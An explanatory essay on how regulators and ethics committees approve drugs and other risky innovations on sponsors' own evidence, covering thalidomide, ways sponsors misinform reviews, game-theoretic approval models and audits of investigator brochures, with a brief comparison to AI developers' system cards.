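# How review bodies approve high-risk innovations on their sponsors' evidence, and what guards against misinformed approval

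## How approval on a sponsor's evidence works

A review body is any committee, regulator or certifier whose permission someone needs before putting a risky innovation into use. Drug regulators decide which medicines companies may sell, aviation authorities decide which aircraft may carry passengers, and ethics committees decide which experiments on people may start. Few review bodies run the decisive tests themselves. The sponsor (the drug company, surgeon, aircraft maker or AI developer seeking permission) runs or pays for the tests and submits the results, which the review body uses to decide. The party with the most to gain from approval therefore also assembles the case for it. Medicine has worked this way for more than sixty years, and developers of advanced AI have recently adopted something similar.

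### One drug's path

In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs. A drug's sponsor starts in the laboratory and then tests the compound on animals, generally of two or more species, including a rodent and a non-rodent, because a drug may affect species differently. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, these tests measure how much of the drug enters the blood, how toxic the drug and its breakdown products are, and how fast the body gets rid of them. The sponsor does this work before the law requires it to involve the FDA.

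Before testing a drug in people, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application, or IND. It contains the animal results, manufacturing details, the trial plan (the protocol) and any data from earlier human use. FDA specialists have 30 days to review it, and the trial may begin if they do not object. If the risk looks unreasonable, or the application contains too little information to judge it, they can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's guide to clinical research, *Step 3*, and staff more often send comments. In September 2026 the agency launched a pilot to speed up this stage (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). Under the plan in the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the sponsor works with a research institution, such as an academic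 medical centre or a contract research firm, which helps to write the application rather than check it.

An ethics committee must also approve the trial. In the United States this is an institutional review board (IRB), which has at least five members, some of them experts and some lay. They do no testing themselves, but read the protocol, the form that volunteers will sign and usually the investigator brochure, in which the sponsor summarizes its laboratory, animal and earlier human evidence. *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* (Bunnik, de Jongh and Massey, 2022) reports a lecture in which the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued that these committees carry more responsibility than people assume. He said that regulators defer to them on whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that they have little guidance on how promising a treatment must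 look before anyone tries it on a person. *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?* (Lavery, 2011) adds that committee members often have no deep grounding in research design or statistics. If so, they may be poorly placed to judge whether animal evidence justifies exposing people to a treatment, and they rely largely on the sponsor's summary to do it.

Trials on people then run in three phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

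| Phase | People in the trial | Length | What the sponsor wants to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

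Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase gives six or seven of every hundred drugs entering Phase 1 that get past Phase 3. The sponsor pays for the trials. Physicians called investigators give the drug and record what happens, and the sponsor collects and analyses their records. FDA staff will advise on trial design if the sponsor asks, but the sponsor doesn't have to follow the advice. Late in Phase 3, a company has been spending money on the drug for years and can recover it only if the drug is approved.

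The company then files a new drug application, which can run to 15 sections and must include all the relevant data it collected. FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review it, aiming to finish within ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that might be a marked improvement. They also analyse samples and inspect the factory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. But they do not repeat the trials. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* states that the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself".

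### Three different permissions

The path above contains two separate decisions. Permission to test on people depends on whether a small group may reasonably face the risk. An IND is legally an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs between states and, the FDA stresses, "not an application for marketing approval". If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the sponsor may begin testing. Permission to sell depends on whether the benefits outweigh the risks for everyone who will take the drug, and the sponsor must wait for explicit approval.

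Most engineering approvals are a third kind of decision, certification of a design. An aviation authority certifies a model of airliner, and the maker may then build copies of it. For many medical devices in the European Union, the certifier is a notified body, a private organisation that a government authorises and the manufacturer pays. A certifier checks whether the design meets written requirements, so even a diligent review can miss a hazard that the requirements leave out. A certificate also covers only one design, so it matters a great deal who decides whether an altered product is still the same design.

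### Why the sponsor carries the burden

The sponsor bears the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against approval. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without approval, and the application must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows refusal when there is too little information to judge safety or no substantial evidence of effect, so the FDA can turn down a drug without showing that it is dangerous. Kimmelman defends the same presumption on moral grounds, arguing that drugs, operations, vaccines and devices are all "born guilty" and remain poisons until someone works out how to use them to benefit patients.

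There are practical reasons for having the sponsor do the testing as well. One is cost. *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, in European Pharmaceutical Review, quotes Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, two senior FDA officials at the time, as saying that a single pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval rests, can cost $30 million to $150 million. Most candidates fail, so a government that ran the trials would spend most of the money on drugs that never reach the market. The sponsor also knows how it makes the compound, what happened in the animal tests and which doses it gave up on, and an outside tester would have to learn all this from the sponsor. By definition, the sponsor is whoever assumes responsibility for marketing the drug and obeying the law, and a company that will be liable for a product has some reason to find its faults early. An agency that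 ran the trials itself would also be reviewing its own work.

These are good reasons for the sponsor to pay for the test, but much weaker reasons for it to choose the tester, control the test and decide which results to pass on. In drug development, the sponsor generally does all four. Applicants also help fund the reviewer. According to the Congressional Research Service, user fees have supplied part of the budget of the FDA's drugs programme since 1992, initially to clear a backlog of applications.

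### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The American rule that a drug sponsor must prove its case and wait for an answer dates from 1962. Under the previous law, passed in 1938, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and it could start selling 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that companies also routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to "try them out".

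Thalidomide was a sedative from West Germany that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. In 1960 the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a recently hired FDA medical officer. She found the evidence more anecdotal than clinical. She had noticed German reports of harm, and she asked for data on safety in pregnancy. The company pressed her to approve the drug, but she refused. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently connected the drug with severe malformations in newborns. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, by Tantibanchachai, puts the worldwide total at more than ten thousand.

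Kelsey ran no experiment. She read the sponsor's file, judged the evidence too thin and compared it with information from elsewhere, which is about the most a reviewer can do without running tests. But her celebrated refusal covered only sales, and nobody was controlling the testing. While the application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Seventeen deformed infants were born in the United States as a result. The FDA had not known of the distribution, according to its *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

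Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that October. They required a company to prove with adequate and well-controlled studies that its drug was both safe and effective, and the company could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. Before testing a drug on people, the company had to send the FDA an outline of the study and get the participants' informed consent. After approval, it had to report serious side effects. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) recounts how the change affected one drug, Lutrexin. Under the 1938 law, the FDA told the maker, Hynson, that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims of effectiveness, but allowed the drug onto the market because the agency could judge only safety. An expert panel reviewed the drug again under the new law and found the evidence still insufficient, and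 the FDA moved to withdraw approval.

### The two errors

Critics of the amendments pointed to the drugs that the new rule kept off the market. According to Tantibanchachai, the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drug entities a year before 1962 and 15.7 a year in the decade after. The drop alone cannot settle the argument, because it does not distinguish useful drugs from useless ones.

A review body can approve something it should have stopped (a false approval) or stop something it should have approved (a false rejection). False approvals harm patients, passengers or other users, often in ways that newspapers can report, and the review body takes the blame. False rejections harm the people whom the product would have helped, most of whom never find out, and the sponsor, who loses the investment. Officials therefore have a personal reason to favour refusal or delay, while sponsors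 push hard for approval.

Requiring more evidence makes a review body less likely to approve a useless drug but more likely to reject a useful one. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck, the conventional limit, and a useful drug has a 90% chance of passing. If the sponsor must succeed in two independent trials, the useless drug's chance falls to 1 in 1,600, but the useful drug's chance falls to 81% and the trials cost roughly twice as much.

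American practice has been moving along this scale. The FDA historically read the statute as requiring two trials, and in 1997 Congress expressly allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 Makary and Prasad announced that one trial would be the default, but both have since left their posts. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a June draft not yet in force, treats a single trial as a routine option but not the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*.

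Deva Puranam, a former industry quality official, objected that the single-trial default would let outlier results pass for breakthroughs. The arithmetic supports his objection, but Makary and Prasad's reply matters well beyond their own proposal. They argued that if the control group gets a poor treatment or the sponsor writes the statistical plan after seeing the results, "erroneous conclusions may be reached even with two, three, or four studies". The figure of 1 in 1,600 accounts only for luck, so requiring a second trial does not protect against a flaw that the sponsor builds into both.

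### Five ways to misinform a review

A review body can make a bad decision without being misinformed. In the British trial of TGN1412, a drug that acts on the immune system, six healthy volunteers suffered multiple organ failure at a fraction of the dose that macaques had tolerated. One theory is that the laboratory animals had few or none of the memory cells behind the reaction. If so, Lavery points out, no reviewer could have learned of the danger from the animal data. A review is misinformed when the sponsor knows, or could readily find out, something that would change the decision, and the review body decides without it. This can happen in five ways.

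The crudest form of false evidence is fabricated data, meaning results for patients who never existed, measurements never taken, or real records that were altered. US regulators can refuse to approve a drug if its application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, but a reviewer who sees only the tables cannot tell competently invented numbers from real ones. Someone has to check the original records or repeat the measurements.

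A sponsor can select its data without reporting a single false number. It reports the trial that succeeded and leaves out the one that failed, or reports only the two outcomes in ten that were favorable. A visit to the clinic will not expose this, because the data in the file are accurate. The duty to submit all relevant data is meant to prevent such omissions, but a reviewer can hardly ask for a study he has never heard of. An ethics committee that has only a summary is even less able to notice what is missing.

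A demonstration can be genuine and complete and still not represent normal use, because the sponsor picks the patients, the dose and the rival treatment. Drugs often work less well in ordinary practice than in tightly controlled trials, because ordinary patients may have other illnesses, take other medicines or not take the full dose. Sponsors and reviewers can also honestly disagree about what counts as representative. In February 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's influenza vaccine, saying that the comparison group had not received the best available standard of care. Moderna's chief executive answered that the comparison vaccine was FDA-approved and that the company and the agency had agreed on the study beforehand. A week later the FDA accepted the application for review, on condition that Moderna run a further study in older adults once the vaccine is on the market.

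The product may also change after the review, so that the public gets something other than what the reviewers examined, such as a compound from a new factory, a reworked flight control, or a software update. FDA chemists check that a sponsor can make the same drug every time, since otherwise "one would not know what was really being used in the patients". Sponsors should also describe any difference between the product given to animals and the product meant for people. Reviewers can still miss a change, because the sponsor is usually the first to know of it and often decides whether it is big enough to mention.

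Last, a sponsor can avoid review by calling an experiment something that doesn't need permission. In 1960, when only sales needed permission, thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans under the label "trial". Now that trials need permission, a sponsor can call an experiment "treatment" instead. Surgery leaves the most room for this because, as Bunnik and colleagues note, surgeons have traditionally improved their methods step by step in the operating theatre and seldom by randomised trial. A new operation can pass as a variation on ordinary care, and then reviewers' skill in assessing evidence doesn't help because they never receive any.

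### The counterpart in AI

The closest equivalent to a sponsor's file in advanced AI is the system card, in which a developer reports its own tests of a model's capabilities and risks, and usually the safeguards it has added. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the card. Before release, the readers are mainly the developer's own staff, along with any outside evaluators and government institutes it has given access, under arrangements that are still largely voluntary. Most other people see the card when the model is released. In the United States, the developer decides whether to release the model, without having to wait for a regulator's approval as drug companies have had to since 1962.

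## What economic and statistical models predict

Economists and statisticians have built models in which the sponsor wants approval, the reviewer wants to decide correctly, and both reason well. These models leave out most of what happens in a real review, but they can be solved exactly, and they show which bad approvals still happen when every number the sponsor submits is true.

### Honest tests designed to pass

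*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the simplest of these models with a prosecutor and a judge, and the model applies directly to approval. Suppose the sponsor and the reviewer both know that 30% of products are safe. The reviewer approves a product if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The sponsor does not know whether its own product is safe, and wants approval either way. It designs the test and is legally required to report both the design and the result in full.

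With no test, the reviewer rejects everything. With a perfect test, she approves the 30% of products that are safe. The sponsor can get more products approved with a less accurate test that passes every safe product and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones then pass. Each product that passes is 50% likely to be safe, which is enough for the reviewer to approve all 60. Half of the products she approves are unsafe, even though no result is falsified and she knows exactly how the sponsor designed the test.

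The sponsor can let at most 3/7 of unsafe products pass, because a more lenient test would leave a passing product less than 50% likely to be safe. The reviewer gains nothing from the evidence, because she decides correctly on 70 products out of 100 (30 approvals and 40 rejections), the same number as if she rejected everything unread.

The reviewer can protect herself by requiring 90% confidence that a product is safe before she approves it. The sponsor's best test would then pass only 1 in 21 unsafe products. About 33 products in 100 would win approval, and about 3 of those would be unsafe. This works only if she keeps to the rule. When a product is 60% likely to be safe, approving it is better than rejecting it, and a sponsor who expects her to approve it will go back to designing tests that leave her only 50% confident.

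Real sponsors design their own trials, but they can hardly tune one to pass exactly 3/7 of bad products. They may be able to get the same approval rate by choosing when to stop collecting data. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied a sponsor who controls only that choice. If research is free and the sponsor loses nothing by waiting, it continues until the reviewer's confidence that the product is good either reaches 50% or falls to zero. Honestly reported evidence cannot change that confidence on average, so if it starts at 30%, it must reach 50% in 60% of cases, the same share that the tuned trial would get approved.

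Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sponsor cannot distort or conceal a result. They give drug trials as an example, since companies must submit the trial design to the FDA beforehand. They also prove that a sponsor who can hide or misstate results does no better against a rational reviewer, because she will discount its claims. The sponsor can therefore win approval more than 60% of the time only if the reviewer is wrong about how it produced the evidence.

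### When a useless drug is worth testing

In the persuasion model, testing is free and the sponsor knows no more about its product than the reviewer does. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions. In its example, each company knows whether its drug works, the regulator does not, and a trial costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the trial, and an effective one has an 80% chance.

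Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing it. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect $5 million from testing it, which is less than the trial costs. It doesn't run the trial, and every drug that reaches the market works. If approval brings $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million from the same trial, a net gain of $40 million, so it tests the drug. Suppose companies then test 2,000 useless drugs and 100 effective ones. If 100 of the useless drugs and 80 of the effective ones pass, 100 of the 180 approved drugs, or 56%, don't work.

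A useless drug is not worth testing if its chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, is no more than the cost of the trial. Put the other way round:

false-approval rate ≤ cost of the trial ÷ profit from approval

The limit is 10% when approval brings $100 million and 1% when it brings $1 billion, so a uniform 5% is stricter than necessary for the smaller prize and too lax for the larger one. Bates and colleagues show that cutting the rate to 0.5% would deter bluffing sponsors in the billion-dollar case. But under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a trial that detects 80% of effective drugs at the 5% level would detect only about 46% at 0.5%, and the sponsor would need nearly twice as many patients to get back to 80%.

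Bates and colleagues then applied the condition to three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The third version is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial that succeeded and one that did not. The last column below is the cost divided by the chance of passing.

| What the sponsor must show | Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected result if approval brings $1 billion | If it brings $10 billion | If it brings $100 billion | Profit at which bluffing starts to pay |
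|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | About $1 billion |

The two-trial rule deters bluffing for all but a handful of the best-selling drugs in history. Makary and Prasad's single-trial default looks like a much weaker deterrent. If one trial costs $25 million and a useless drug has the conventional 1 in 40 chance of passing it, bluffing pays once approval is worth more than $1 billion. In practice, drugs approved on a single trial have had to show stronger results. Bates and colleagues cite a review of drugs approved on one pivotal trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding those for cancer and rare diseases, which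 found that every drug had a result that a useless drug would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of producing.

The table probably overstates the temptation to bluff. The $50 million trial cost is deliberately low, because a bluffer would choose a small, cheap trial. Using another estimate, an average of $255 million for a final trial, would raise every figure in the last column fivefold. Lawsuits, lost reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for a marginal drug also make bluffing less attractive.

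The assumption that companies know whether their drugs work has the opposite effect. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, let the company be unsure. In the earlier $100 million case, the 5% test keeps out every company that knows its drug is useless. But a company that thinks its drug is 93% likely to be useless can still break even, because the small chance that the drug works raises its overall chance of approval to 10%. If all applicants were like this, their formula implies that 47% of approved drugs would be useless. That is the worst case, since more confident companies would also apply and cautious ones would want better odds. Even so, a regulator may need to be much stricter than is necessary to deter companies that know their drugs are useless.

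### Contracts built on e-values

A threshold that depends on profit is hard for the regulator to set, because the company knows its market better. Bates and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with a licence that caps the company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. Before the trial, the company chooses the formula for calculating the cap from the result. The regulator accepts any formula under which a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial cost.

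The cap divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test (here, that the drug is useless) is true. It works like a bet at fair odds. A company that stakes $10 million on a useless drug can expect to get back at most $10 million. A formula may therefore give a useless drug a 5% chance of a $200 million licence or a 1% chance of a $1 billion licence, but not a 5% chance of a $1 billion licence, which would be worth $50 million on average.

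A company with an effective drug and a billion-dollar market would do best to choose the all-or-nothing test at the 1% level. This choice satisfies the deterrence condition without the regulator having to know the size of the market. A company with a smaller market would choose a less strict test, so useful drugs that earn little would have a better chance of approval than under a uniform 5% level.

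Bates and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind, and no others, give the regulator the best possible worst case. If nearly every candidate is useless, any rule that lets useless drugs make money will fill the market with them. The criterion is cautious, since a regulator who rejected everything would have an equally good worst case. They therefore also recommend offering companies every acceptable formula, to keep as many good drugs as possible in the process.

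The proposal is far from current practice, since the FDA does not cap prices or profits. The regulator would also have to know what the trial cost, because a company could get a looser test by overstating its spending. But past spending is easier to check than a sales forecast.

### Payment in stages

Evidence on a drug builds up over years, and companies want to start selling before the last result comes in. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the contract to this situation. The regulator keeps a running e-value, which rises when new data favour the drug and falls when they don't, and promises a payment the first time it reaches each of several levels. A payment could be permission to sell in one part of the market. If the company pays C to enter and receives a payment r at each evidence level a, the contract deters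 useless drugs as long as

sum of (r ÷ a) ≤ C

This works because of a theorem called Ville's inequality. If the drug is useless, the chance that the running e-value ever reaches level a is at most 1 in a, no matter when the company decides to stop. A payment of r at that level therefore costs the regulator at most r ÷ a on average. Suppose that entry costs $10 million, and that the company receives $100 million at level 20 and another $1 billion at level 200. Each payment then costs the regulator at most $5 million on average (100 ÷ 20 and 1,000 ÷ 200), and these limits add up to the $10 million cost of entry.

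Under this scheme, paying the first $100 million for early access doubles the evidence that the company needs for the rest. With no early payment, the regulator could have offered the $1 billion at level 100. If the regulator paid the $100 million at level 10 and kept the second payment at its current level, the sum would be $15 million, and a company with a useless drug could expect to gain as much as $5 million.

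Ordinary significance tests offer no such protection when a company can check the data repeatedly and stop when the results happen to look good. Ramdas and Wang blame this practice for much of scientists' recent trouble reproducing published results. The new guarantee covers the company's average earnings but not the harm to patients who take a useless drug between the first and last payments. The company also keeps its early payments if later evidence is unfavorable. Today's accelerated approvals have no such budget, because companies may sell without a profit cap while they collect the remaining evidence.

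### Who decides when research stops

In Chugg and colleagues' model, either side can end the research. Henry and Ottaviani ask which side should have that power. In their model, the sponsor pays for research as long as it continues, the results are public, and each result changes everyone's estimate of how likely the product is to be good. They compare three arrangements and match them loosely to periods of American drug law.

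Early in the twentieth century, companies decided when to bring a drug to market, and doctors could only choose whether to use it. A sponsor with this control stops research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for approval, so false approvals are common. The 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence. A reviewer who does not pay for research always wants more of it, and sponsors who foresee these demands abandon their products sooner. As a result, there are fewer false approvals but more false rejections. Since 1962 the FDA has been able to commit to a standard before the research begins. The best standard to announce is somewhat lower than the one the reviewer would insist on case by case, because sponsors continue their research when they have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard. Both the reviewer and the sponsor do better with this commitment than without it.

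Whether a fixed standard also beats leaving the sponsor in charge depends on costs. If research and delay cost nothing, a reviewer who commits in advance makes no errors. As research gets more expensive, sponsors give up on good products too early under every arrangement, but they do so least often when they control the timing. Above a certain cost, total welfare is highest with the sponsor in charge.

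This surprising argument for weak regulation relies on two assumptions. The first is that a dollar of the sponsor's profit counts as much toward the total as a dollar of benefit to patients, which a regulator whose job is to protect patients would not accept. The second is that the results are public and verifiable, and the anecdotal evidence that Richardson-Merrell sent the FDA on thalidomide would hardly have met that condition.

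The models so far treat the reviewer as one person, but ethics committees and advisory panels vote. In *Consensus Building* (2007), Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole studied a sponsor who must win over a group. Each member can either examine the proposal, which takes effort, or follow a colleague. The sponsor's best plan is often to inform a few key members whose support will sway the others. Suppose one member thinks a trial is 40% likely to be acceptable and needs 50% to vote for it. If a colleague whose judgement she trusts has read the file and supports the trial, her estimate may rise to 60%, and she votes yes without reading the file. The sponsor's plan works best when the members think alike. It should also work well on the committees that Lavery describes, where few people can assess animal data or statistics, so five votes may rest on one expert's reading of the sponsor's summary.

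### The cost of a strict threshold

The harm a strict threshold does by keeping out effective drugs depends on how ill the patients are. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat chose thresholds by weighing the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. According to Bates and colleagues, the paper recommended false-approval rates from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug.

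Figures that Bates and colleagues take from the same work show why the range is so wide. For a severe disease, the benefit of approving an effective drug is ten times the harm of approving a useless one. For a mild disease, the benefit is only four-sevenths of the harm. Approval is therefore worthwhile if the drug has better than a 1 in 11 chance of working for the severe disease, or better than 7 in 11 for the mild one, a difference that a uniform 5% threshold does not take into account.

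Bates and colleagues object that this analysis takes the supply of drugs as given. At a 30% threshold, a company could profitably test a useless drug whenever approval was worth more than about 3.3 times the cost of the trial, and companies have plenty of abandoned compounds to choose from. The two arguments conflict most over drugs for common, deadly diseases, because the severity of the disease is a reason to relax the threshold and the size of the market is a reason to tighten it.

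*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models both false approvals and false rejections, and lets companies choose how many patients to enrol. It identifies a critical approval threshold, at which a company whose product is exactly as good as the existing treatment would just break even. Companies with worse products already stay out at that threshold, so tightening it further prevents no false approvals and only deters companies whose good products would earn little. The regulator sees little of this loss, because those companies never apply. The figures it does see can also mislead it. When a regulator relaxes its threshold, the failure rate among good products may rise, because companies whose products are only slightly better than the existing treatment now apply and often fail.

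Hossain and colleagues estimated the critical threshold from published costs and revenues for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines. In each category, the threshold was near the commonly used 5% for a product with roughly median revenue. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, it was between 10% and 20%, which suggests that the usual rule may discourage some useful drugs with lower revenue.

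This is the closest any of these models comes to a test on real data, but the test is weak because the costs and revenues are rough and vary severalfold within a category. The data also do not include which drugs work, so we cannot tell from them whether companies with useless drugs refrain from seeking approval.

The answer also depends heavily on which costs count. Bates and colleagues count $50 million for the final trials, so their formula gives a threshold of 1% for a drug worth $5 billion. Hossain and colleagues use a median fixed cost of $648 million for a cancer drug, which includes earlier research and would raise the threshold to 13%. The smaller figure better fits a company deciding whether to start Phase 3, because it has already spent the research money and cannot recover it by stopping. The larger figure fits a company deciding whether to develop a drug at all, when it can hardly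 know whether the drug works. The stricter 1% threshold therefore looks closer to right for deterring companies that know their drug is useless.

### Hidden choices and false data

All of these results assume that the data are genuine. Bates and colleagues state that their model has no hidden action affecting the outcome of a trial, and Hossain and colleagues set falsified results aside, arguing that the legal and reputational risks are high. The models above also omit two of the five ways to misinform a review: changing the product afterwards and avoiding review altogether. Theorists have begun to work on changes made after review. Chugg and colleagues mention a contract that Velasevic and others designed to protect users of AI services from a provider that covertly downgrades its model.

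Hidden choices can make bluffing profitable even for the $100 million drug, where a 5% test was strict enough to deter it. Running trials in secret and reporting only a lucky one would not pay, because the company would need 20 trials on average, at $10 million each. But choosing among outcomes within a single trial costs almost nothing. If the company measures ten independent outcomes and reports whichever one succeeds, a useless drug passes 40% of the time, and the company expects to gain $30 million. With a stricter threshold of 0.5%, the drug would pass only about 5% of the time, and the company would expect to lose money.

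No threshold stops a company that invents its data, because it can invent data good enough for any threshold. Deterrence then depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Suppose the company still spends $10 million and is certain to win approval unless inspectors expose it first. If they catch one fabricator in ten, the penalty must reach $800 million before fabrication stops being profitable. If they catch half, $80 million is enough. Both figures assume that the inspectors report what they find, but inspectors paid by the sponsor have a reason to stay silent.

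## What comparisons of submissions with the full record show

In most of the models above, the reviewer sees every result and knows how the sponsor obtained it. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing a fuller record of the same research with what sponsors gave to ethics committees, doctors or investors. Few such comparisons exist, because the fuller record is usually confidential.

### Animal experiments in investigator brochures

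Before a drug is tested in people, the evidence that it might help patients comes largely from experiments in which researchers give animals a version of the disease and then treat them. Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures*, examined how sponsors describe these experiments to ethics committees. They obtained 109 brochures for Phase 1 or Phase 2 trials, which three German committees had approved between 2010 and 2016. The brochures described 708 animal experiments.

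Very few of the descriptions mention the usual guards against bias. Only 4% mention assigning animals to treatment at random, which stops a researcher from giving the drug to the healthier ones. None mention blinding, which keeps whoever measures the outcome from knowing which animals got the drug. A quarter give the number of animals, typically eight to a group, but none explain why the researchers chose that number. For 89% of the experiments, the brochure cites no published report that a committee member could look up.

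The researchers may have taken precautions that the brochure leaves out. Wieschowski's team could check this for the 80 experiments whose published reports the brochures did cite:

| Detail | Brochures that give it | Journal articles that give it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of animals | 8 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| Control group | 30 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Condition of the animals at the start | 5 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
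| Random assignment | 1 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Blinded measurement of outcomes | 0 of 80 | 4 of 80 |

So the brochures left out much that was already public. Many of the experiments also seem to have been weak, since most of the articles don't mention random assignment or blinding either.

According to the brochures, the drug had an effect in 90% of the experiments, no effect in 6%, and unclear results in the rest. Such a high success rate is hard to explain with groups this small. With eight animals in each group, a conventional significance test would detect an effect of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the animals vary) a little less than half the time. Even if every drug had an effect that large, a complete record would contain slightly more failures than successes. To succeed 90% of the time, the drugs would need an average effect of about one and three-quarter standard deviations.

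Some animal models may produce effects that large. The brochures may have counted as successes some results that would not have passed a test of statistical significance, since only 23% of the descriptions give a p-value, or the sponsors may have left out failures. Wieschowski and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, but they doubted that the drugs had succeeded every time. A good research programme should produce some failures on purpose, for example by finding the dose at which the drug stops working.

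A committee can't weigh benefits against risks from a file like this. The median brochure describes five experiments. A sponsor whose five experiments all succeeded could submit the same brochure as one that ran twenty and left out fifteen failures. The first sponsor has a promising drug and the second probably doesn't, but the committee can't tell them apart.

Wieschowski's team approached the chairs of six committees and three agreed to take part, so the sample was not random. Only seven of the brochures were for drugs that nobody had taken before. But the faults probably extend beyond these three committees. Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2020) reported the same problems in *Levelling the Translational Gap for Animal to Human Efficacy Data*, from an early analysis of brochures they had collected themselves. Only a few of those brochures justified the choice of animal model,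 and none compared it with the alternatives.

### Looking beyond the sponsor's own drug

In *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, Kimmelman and London (2011) had already proposed a remedy. Reviewers would check how well the animal experiments guarded against bias and how closely they resembled the planned treatment of patients. They would also find out how similar drugs had fared in people, because every drug that gets this far has promising animal results, so those results alone do little to separate good candidates from bad ones.

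Kimmelman and London's main example is semagacestat, Eli Lilly's drug for Alzheimer's disease, meant to reduce production of the protein amyloid. Patients who took it did worse than those on a placebo and had more skin cancer. By then, eight other drugs aimed at amyloid had failed in randomised trials or proved too toxic. A committee that knew this would have expected less of semagacestat, however good its animal results were. For Parkinson's disease, they list seven randomised trials of transplanted cells or surgically delivered treatments. Treated patients did no better than the comparison group in any of them.

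A poor record for similar drugs justifies modest expectations, but not necessarily refusal. The FDA has since approved antibodies that target amyloid, and a rule against trying again would have blocked them. Kimmelman and London would allow a trial with poor prospects if it would teach researchers enough and volunteers were told not to expect a benefit.

It can also be hard to decide which drugs count as similar. Lavery points out that regulators have approved many drugs without anyone knowing how they work. Reviewers can also learn only from disclosed failures. More than five years after people first took semagacestat, its animal studies were still unpublished.

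Wieschowski and colleagues therefore propose that sponsors state in each brochure whether it covers all the animal evidence and, if not, how they chose what to include. A sponsor that left out a failed experiment would then have to admit the omission or lie about it.

### How committee chairs rate their own boards

*Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of IRB chairs, co-chairs and vice-chairs at US medical schools and research hospitals. Of the 259 who were eligible, 148 answered. 91% rated their board "excellent" or "very good" at weighing risks against benefits in early trials. Yet 38% did not call their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks to participants. The share was also 38% for the direct benefits, and 42% for the value of the knowledge the trial would produce.

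These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a board could be mostly prepared and still do very good work. Most of the less confident chairs chose "mostly prepared", and none thought their board was unprepared. But a chair's rating is poor evidence of quality, because a board that doesn't notice a brochure is misleading will think the review went well. In 2009 one American board approved a trial of a device that government investigators had made up.

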